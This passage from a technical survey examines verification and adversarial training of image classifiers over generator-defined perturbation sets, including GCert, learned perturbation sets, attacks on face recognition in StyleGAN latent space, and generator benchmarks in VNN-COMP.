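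The segment also starts from $G(z)$, the generator's copy of the photograph, and not from the photograph itself. Running the classifier on the real photograph takes a moment and settles that one picture, but not the same person photographed with real glasses. (Guarantees on how well a learned set covers real changes need separate data and a separate argument.)

In reply to one version of this worry, Yuan and colleagues argue that edits the generator never saw in training are outside the scope of any certifier, and that a user who wants a new edit can add it by fine-tuning the generator. Every certificate does fix its set in advance, and DeepG's proof about rotation gives no guarantee against fog. But someone who knows DeepG's formula can tell whether a particular picture belongs to the set. With GCert, they would have to search the latent space for a code that reproduces the picture, and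 a failed search would not prove that the picture is outside the set. Fine-tuning also changes the pictures the generator produces for the old edits, so the user would have to recompute the earlier certificates.

GCert gives an exact answer for every image that a given generator produces along a given segment, including edits such as hair and artistic style for which no formula exists. Extending this result to a guarantee about photographs requires further argument. The two properties meant to provide that argument are encouraged in training but not proved.

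### Later work in latent space

No one seems to have independently re-evaluated GCert since 2023, and verification through generators remains a small field. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (2023), which also uses a trained encoder and decoder to define its set of pictures, reports only two earlier verification methods that used an autoencoder.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* instead applies randomized smoothing to the latent code. It adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.30 to every entry and certifies a Euclidean radius around the code. This ball covers short moves in all directions, so nobody has to choose or name a direction, and the method works with any generator design. However, the guarantee is probabilistic and applies to a vote over noisy copies of the code. The ball also includes changes to several attributes together,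 some of which may change the right answer.

The paper compares an ordinary classifier with one that first computes human-readable concepts. On CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs, the ordinary classifier generally had higher accuracy and larger certified radii, especially with more noise. On the original split of RIVAL-10, both classifiers kept 100% accuracy at every noise level and had almost the same radii, so the test was evidently too easy to separate them. As with GCert, the inputs came from the generator, so neither result shows how the classifiers would perform on new photographs.

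## Certifying several attributes at once and training against them

GCert and GenProve each certify images along a single line in latent space, but real photographs usually differ in more than one attribute. For example, two photographs of the same woman may differ in head pose, glasses and smile. Separate certificates for these three attributes would not cover the combined change, because each certificate holds the other two attributes fixed.

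Covering the combinations takes a region of latent space with one dimension per attribute, and exact methods soon become too expensive there. A layer of $n$ ReLU neurons cuts a line into at most $n+1$ pieces, but it can cut a region of $k$ dimensions into as many as

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}$$

pieces. With 1,000 neurons, that is 1,001 pieces for a line, about 500,000 for a flat sheet and 8.3 trillion for five attributes, before the second layer has cut anything. Real generators probably stay far below the maximum, as they do along a line. Even so, methods for whole regions usually avoid listing the pieces. They bound the network's output with straight lines and split the region where the bounds are too loose, or they take a vote over random codes.

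Somebody also has to choose the region, and with several attributes it has too many corners for people to inspect on every photograph.

### Learning the region from pairs of pictures

In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (2020), Wong and Kolter learn the region of allowed perturbations from examples. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), Wu, Tagomori and colleagues describe this method and build their own verifier on it.

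The training data are pairs $(x,\tilde x)$ of a clean picture and a changed one, such as a street sign without snow and the same sign with snow. A conditional variational autoencoder learns from them with three networks. An encoder sees both pictures and proposes a distribution $q$ of codes that describe the change. A generator $G$ receives the clean picture and a code $u$, and tries to reproduce the changed picture. The third network sees only the clean picture and predicts the mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ of the codes to expect. In its usual form, the training loss is

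$$\mathbb E_{u\sim q}\,\|G(x,u)-\tilde x\|^2+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\mathcal N(\mu(x),\sigma(x)^2)\big).$$

The first term measures how badly the generator reproduces $\tilde x$. The second grows when the encoder uses codes that are unlikely given the clean image alone.

A new photograph has no changed partner, so the encoder is of no use after training. What remains is the generator and the predicted distribution, and these define the perturbation set

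$$S(x)=\{G(x,\mu(x)+z\,\sigma(x)):\|z\|\le\delta\}.$$

The variable $z$ is the deviation from the expected code, measured in standard deviations, and $\delta$ is the size of the ball. Nobody has to find or name a direction. If the pairs differ in the amount and location of snow, the ball contains both kinds of change and their combinations.

The ball is centred on $G(x,\mu(x))$, which need not be the clean photograph. If every changed picture in the training data contains fog, the expected code $\mu(x)$ probably produces a medium amount of it. A small ball would then cover slightly thinner and thicker fog, but perhaps not the clean photograph.

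### What the two conditions guarantee

Wong and Kolter tie the set to real changes by two numbers. For a real pair $(x,\tilde x)$, there should be some $z$ with

$$\|z\|_2\le\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|G(x,\mu(x)+z\,\sigma(x))-\tilde x\|\le\beta .$$

The left condition places a suitable code near the centre of the ball, and the right condition limits the distance between the generated and real pictures. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the theorem, both conditions hold with high probability if the average loss over the population of pairs is below certain constants. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on that loss.

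This is more than GCert offers, because it connects the generated pictures to measured ones, but a proof about $S(x)$ is still not a proof about photographs. The ball has to be large enough, with $\delta\ge\alpha$. Even then, the real picture can differ from the generated one by up to $\beta$, and the classifier might fail on the real one. Proving robustness to every pixel change of length up to $\beta$ around each generated picture would rule this out, but neither the property that Wu and colleagues verify nor GCert's claim includes that margin.

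Checking the conditions for a new photograph requires the changed version of it, and anyone who has that version can run the classifier on it directly. Held-out pairs of original and changed photographs instead give an estimate of how often the conditions hold. If 990 of 1,000 such pairs meet both conditions, then about 99% of pairs from the same source should too. The estimate does not cover pairs from a different source, such as another camera or a wetter kind of snow.

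Neither condition excludes unrealistic images from the set, so a verifier may still fail to certify a classifier that handles every real change correctly.

Wong and Kolter certified classifiers on these sets by randomized smoothing, adding noise to the code, so their guarantees are probabilistic. Wu and colleagues wanted deterministic guarantees.

### Refining the sigmoid where a proof fails

Their verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network whose input is $z$. The difficulty is the generator's last layer, which uses a sigmoid, $\rho(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. That makes 784 sigmoids for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. A verifier that replaces each sigmoid with two straight lines may fail because the lines are too far apart. Wu and colleagues start with the straight lines and improve them only where necessary:

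1. Bound each sigmoid by one line above it and one below, as DeepPoly and CROWN do.
2. Ask Marabou, a verifier that splits ReLU neurons into cases, for a code and pixel values that respect the bounds and make the classifier wrong. If there are none, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, compare each pixel value in the counterexample with what the sigmoid would really give. If all of them agree, the counterexample is genuine and the classifier is not robust.
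4. If some disagree, add tighter bounds for those sigmoids and go back to step 2.

Suppose the input $t$ of one sigmoid can lie between −2 and 2. DeepPoly's lines allow any output from 0.33 to 0.67 at $t=0$, although the sigmoid gives exactly 0.5. If Marabou's counterexample has $t=0$ and a pixel value of 0.35, no code can produce it. The verifier then adds the lower bound

$$h(t)=\begin{cases}0.5+0.25\,t & t\le 0\\ 0.5+0.19\,t & t>0,\end{cases}$$

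which touches the sigmoid at 0 and stays below it elsewhere in the range. Wu and colleagues prove that two pieces joined at the false point are always enough to exclude it. They add at most 30 of these bounds in the first round and double the allowance each time. When they tried fine-grained bounds for every sigmoid from the start, the verifier ran much more slowly.

To measure the benefit, they took 100 pictures per network and increased $\delta$ in steps of 0.02 until the proof failed or took more than 20 minutes. For shearing on one pair of MNIST networks, DeepPoly alone certified an average $\delta$ of 0.104. Adding Marabou's case splitting raised it to 0.139, and refining the sigmoids raised it to 0.157. For fog on CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.219, 0.273 and 0.287. Refinement helped in all ten combinations of networks, but only by 5% to 13% over case splitting, which on average is less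 than one step of the search.

Refinement made more difference in norm-ball proofs for four sigmoid networks from earlier research. Starting from tighter bounds called PRIMA, it raised the number of certified images from 230 to 299, though one network accounts for more than half of the gain. These comparisons date from 2022. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, has since also added case splitting for sigmoids and other smooth functions.

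### How much of the learned set the proofs cover

The table gives the number of certified pictures out of 100 that an ordinarily trained classifier labelled correctly.

| Learned edit | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scaling | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, shearing | 76 | 4 | 0 |
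| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Average times ran from about 3 seconds to just over 4 minutes per picture.

The radii are small relative to the variation the generator has learned. Because $z$ is measured in standard deviations, the share of expected codes inside the ball follows from the normal distribution. With one latent variable, a ball of radius 0.1 contains 8% of them and a ball of radius 0.5 contains 38%. With two, the shares fall to 0.5% and 12%, and each further variable reduces them again. So even the right-hand column leaves out most of the fog the generator would normally produce for a given picture.

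Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could use such figures to find the edits to which a network is most vulnerable. Comparing edits this way needs care because a value of 0.2, whether for shearing or blur, means a fifth of a standard deviation, and the standard deviation depends on the picture, the generator and the strength of the edits in the training data. The low figures for shearing could mean that the classifier is fragile or that the training pairs had strong shears. The counts also combine proven failures with proofs that ran out of time.

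The title refers to "real-world" shifts, but software produced all the changed pictures. Most of the edits have formulas, so a method such as DeepG could certify them directly in degrees or per cent. Fog best fits the purpose of Wu and colleagues' method. They acknowledge that their classifiers are smaller than common designs such as ResNet.

A failed proof often produces an image that helps locate the problem. If the image shows a readable digit, the classifier is at fault, and if it shows a smudge, the generator needs more training data. Wu and colleagues want this check to be a regular part of verification, which seems right because the two conditions guarantee little about any single photograph.

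### Five named directions on a face

In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) build a region from named directions, whereas a learned ball doesn't show which attribute has changed. A shorter workshop version of the paper followed in 2023 as *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*.

They use StyleGAN, whose codes $w$ have 512 entries, and five directions $v_i$ that an earlier method, InterFaceGAN, had found for pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. An edited face is $G(w+\sum_i\delta_i v_i)$, so the attacker controls five numbers. The same step has very different effects in different directions, and each direction therefore gets its own limit $\epsilon_i$. The limit is 0.8 for the smile, 0.5 for pose, age and glasses, and 0.2 for gender. The permitted edits form an ellipsoid:

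$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big(\frac{\delta_i}{\epsilon_i}\Big)^2\le 1 .$$

An attribute can reach its limit only if the other four stay where they are. If all five move by the same fraction of their limits, each can go only 45% of the way. The ellipsoid fills about 16% of the box with the same limits. It excludes the corners, where every attribute is extreme and the face is least likely to show the same person. This is a sensible answer to the problem of checking all the corners, but the researchers set the limits by inspecting StyleGAN's output themselves. They say the faces "arguably" keep their identity, and no independent viewers confirmed it.

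The attack takes a gradient step and, if the result falls outside the ellipsoid, moves it to the nearest point of the ellipsoid. It repeats this ten times from each of ten random starts. Pérez and colleagues generated 100,000 faces, treated each as a different person and attacked 5,000 of them. The attack succeeds when the network matches the edited face with someone else's picture instead of the original. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against ArcFace and two versions of FaceNet trained on different datasets, when the attacker could change only one attribute or all five.

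| Network | Pose | Age | Gender | Smile | Glasses | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.4% | 15.1% |
| FaceNet, CASIA-WebFace | 0.9% | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 11.3% | 23.1% |
| FaceNet, VGGFace2 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 13.8% | 29.0% |

These figures are the best evidence in this literature for certifying a region and not just a few segments. For ArcFace, the five single-attribute rates add up to 6.2%, so at most 6.2% of the faces could be made to fool the network by changing one attribute, and at least 8.9% fooled it only when attributes changed together. The minimums for the FaceNet networks are 5.3% and 4.7%. Five separate single-attribute certificates could have passed all the faces that required joint changes. A single-attribute search can miss a fooling value, but it should not miss many because it adjusts only one number and has ten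 starts.

Glasses impair recognition the most in every row. Pérez and colleagues point out that people also have trouble recognizing someone who has just started or stopped wearing glasses, and they suggest storing one picture of each person with glasses and one without.

The rates depend on how many people the system has to tell apart. When the researchers increased the collection from 5,000 faces to a million, accuracy under attack fell from roughly 85% to roughly 70%. A larger collection makes an edited face more likely to be close to a stranger's.

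Random starts mattered as much here as they did for rotations. Against ArcFace, ten steps from one start left accuracy at 94.1%, and a single step from each of 20 starts left it at 93.2%. With 20 steps from each of 20 starts, accuracy was 83.0% and still falling slowly.

A second attack, FAB, looks for the smallest edit that fools the network. It fooled ArcFace on all 5,000 faces, but only three of its edits lay inside the ellipsoid, whereas the gradient attack had found 753 there. FAB's edits were therefore often far from the smallest, probably because it tried only ten of the other 99,999 identities for each face. Its average edit was about three times the permitted size, and treating that as the distance to failure would greatly overestimate ArcFace's robustness.

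Some of the successes are doubtful. In randomly selected examples, Pérez and colleagues noticed pictures with artifacts introduced by StyleGAN and pictures of children, for whom a small change in age alters many facial features at once. The share of such cases is unknown.

### A smoothing certificate over the ellipsoid

For the certificate, they add normal noise to the five attribute values, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and average the network's answers. The smoothed network keeps its answer for every edit $\delta$ with

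$$\sqrt{\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\le\;\tfrac12\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

which is the familiar smoothing radius measured in units of the noise. Equal noise in all five directions certifies a ball. Noise in proportion to the limits certifies an ellipsoid of the same shape as the permitted one. Pérez and colleagues tried both on 500 faces, with 10,000 samples per face, and give the size of an ellipsoid as the radius of a ball with equal volume.

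| Average certified size | ArcFace | FaceNet, CASIA-WebFace | FaceNet, VGGFace2 | Size needed to cover the permitted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Ellipsoid | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The last column follows from the limits. A ball must have a radius of 0.8 to include the widest permitted smile. The permitted ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius

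$$(0.5\times0.5\times0.2\times0.8\times0.5)^{1/5}\approx0.46 .$$

Pérez and colleagues note that the ellipsoids are smaller on average than the balls and suspect that a poor choice of noise is the cause. The ellipsoids still suit the task better, because their average size exceeds what is necessary for two of the three networks and nearly reaches it for the third, while the average ball is too small for all three. A ball also has to cover gender edits far beyond the limit of 0.2, where a changed answer may well be correct.

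A few very large regions can raise the average above the necessary size even when most faces aren't safe. Pérez and colleagues call the certified accuracy within the permitted region "remarkably low". They also used the best result over several noise levels, but a deployed system would have to use a single level.

The experiment shows that smoothing works on full-size face-recognition networks, with five attributes at once and without having to follow the generator's layers. They also conclude from the certification results that stronger attacks could fool these networks, but a failed certificate doesn't establish whether such attacks exist. The certificate also applies to the smoothed network, while the attacks targeted the ordinary one. The networks weren't trained on noisy attribute values, so their votes may be divided for reasons that have little to do with any attack.

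StyleGAN generated all the faces, including the unedited ones. This avoids the problem of reproducing a real photograph, but it also means the results were obtained only on generated faces.

### Training on the generator's pictures

A learned set fits directly into the training formula of Mądry and colleagues:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|z\|\le\delta}L\big(\theta,\,G(x,\mu(x)+z\,\sigma(x)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

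The inner search covers a few latent values instead of thousands of pixels. A version that needs less computation skips the search and adds randomly generated pictures to the training data. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, calls the general approach model-based training, where the "model" is a generator that has learned a natural kind of variation. He also tests whether a generator trained on one collection of pictures works for another. That would reduce the need to collect paired pictures, which is laborious because someone has to photograph the same street in sun and in snow.

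Wu and colleagues compared four ways of training an MNIST classifier and tested each against learned shearing. Ordinary training uses only the original pictures. Invariant risk minimization looks for features that predict the label equally well in different training environments. Adversarial training (PGD) uses pixel noise, and model-based augmentation adds pictures with the expected edit. The certified rates are calculated over 500 correctly labelled digits.

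| Training | Accuracy, normal digits | Accuracy, generated shears | Certified, $\delta=0.05$ | Certified, $\delta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Pixel noise | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Model-based augmentation | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Training on the expected edit lowered normal accuracy by less than one point and raised accuracy on sheared digits by nearly 25 points. Pixel noise also helped, but much less, in line with the earlier results for colours and rotations. However, the test somewhat favours the classifier with model-based training, because both its training and test shears were generated, presumably by the same generator. Testing on digits sheared by the exact formula would show how much of the gain carries over, and would be easy to do.

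The classifiers in the second and third rows are within a point of each other in accuracy on sheared digits. Their certified rates are almost equal at the smaller radius, but at the larger radius one has twice the certified rate of the other. Wu and colleagues infer that the classifier with invariant training is much less robust, but its robustness may just be harder to prove. An attack on the same 500 digits would distinguish between these explanations. The proofs also appear to rule out only one chosen wrong label at a time, so a guarantee against all nine wrong labels could be weaker.

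### Generators in the verification competitions

Since 2023, the annual competition for verification programs has offered independent tests on networks that contain a generator. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe two of them in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

In the cGAN benchmark, a generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four latent values for the surroundings. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must prove that this estimate stays within a given range when all five inputs vary at once, each within its own small range. The images are 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. The networks, some convolutional and others vision transformers, have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters.

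Five inputs are few enough for a verifier to split the input region. Halving each range once gives 32 smaller boxes, each with tighter bounds. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would give $2^{3072}$ boxes. A generator can therefore make verification easier even though it adds millions of parameters, provided that the bounds do not become too loose as they pass through its layers.

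The second benchmark, LinearizeNN, is closer to an application because its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. A generator draws the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent values, each between −0.8 and 0.8, that represent the surroundings. The controller, which comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), turns the image into a steering command. The verifier must show that this command stays close to the output of a simple linear formula. An engineer could then analyse the formula instead of the network, with a known margin of error.

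Both benchmarks were in the main track again in 2026, which required votes from at least half of the participating teams. Ladner and colleagues list 21 cGAN problems with a total time limit of six hours, or about 17 minutes each, and 60 LinearizeNN problems with an average limit of 15 minutes. Five of the seven programs in the 2025 ranking entered cGAN, and 11 of 13 did in 2026, so verifying a generator together with a second network has become a standard task for these programs.

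SobolBox, one of the 11, samples the inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. This does not prove the property, and its developer describes the method as unsound. The scoring discourages mistakes by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. In 2026 the organizers stopped accepting counterexamples whose inputs lay slightly outside the stated ranges. With a generator, those ranges define the perturbation set, so a tolerance on them would change what the program has to prove.

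A solved cGAN problem shows that the generator and the discriminator are consistent about the distance, but the proof still succeeds if both are wrong in the same way. Mirman and colleagues had the same difficulty with the moustache attribute.

Each proof also covers only a small part of the latent space. If each problem covered a tenth of the range of each of the five attributes, covering every combination would take $10^5$ problems. At 17 minutes each, one machine would need more than three years. Most problems would probably finish sooner, and many machines could share the work, but a sixth attribute would require ten times as many problems.
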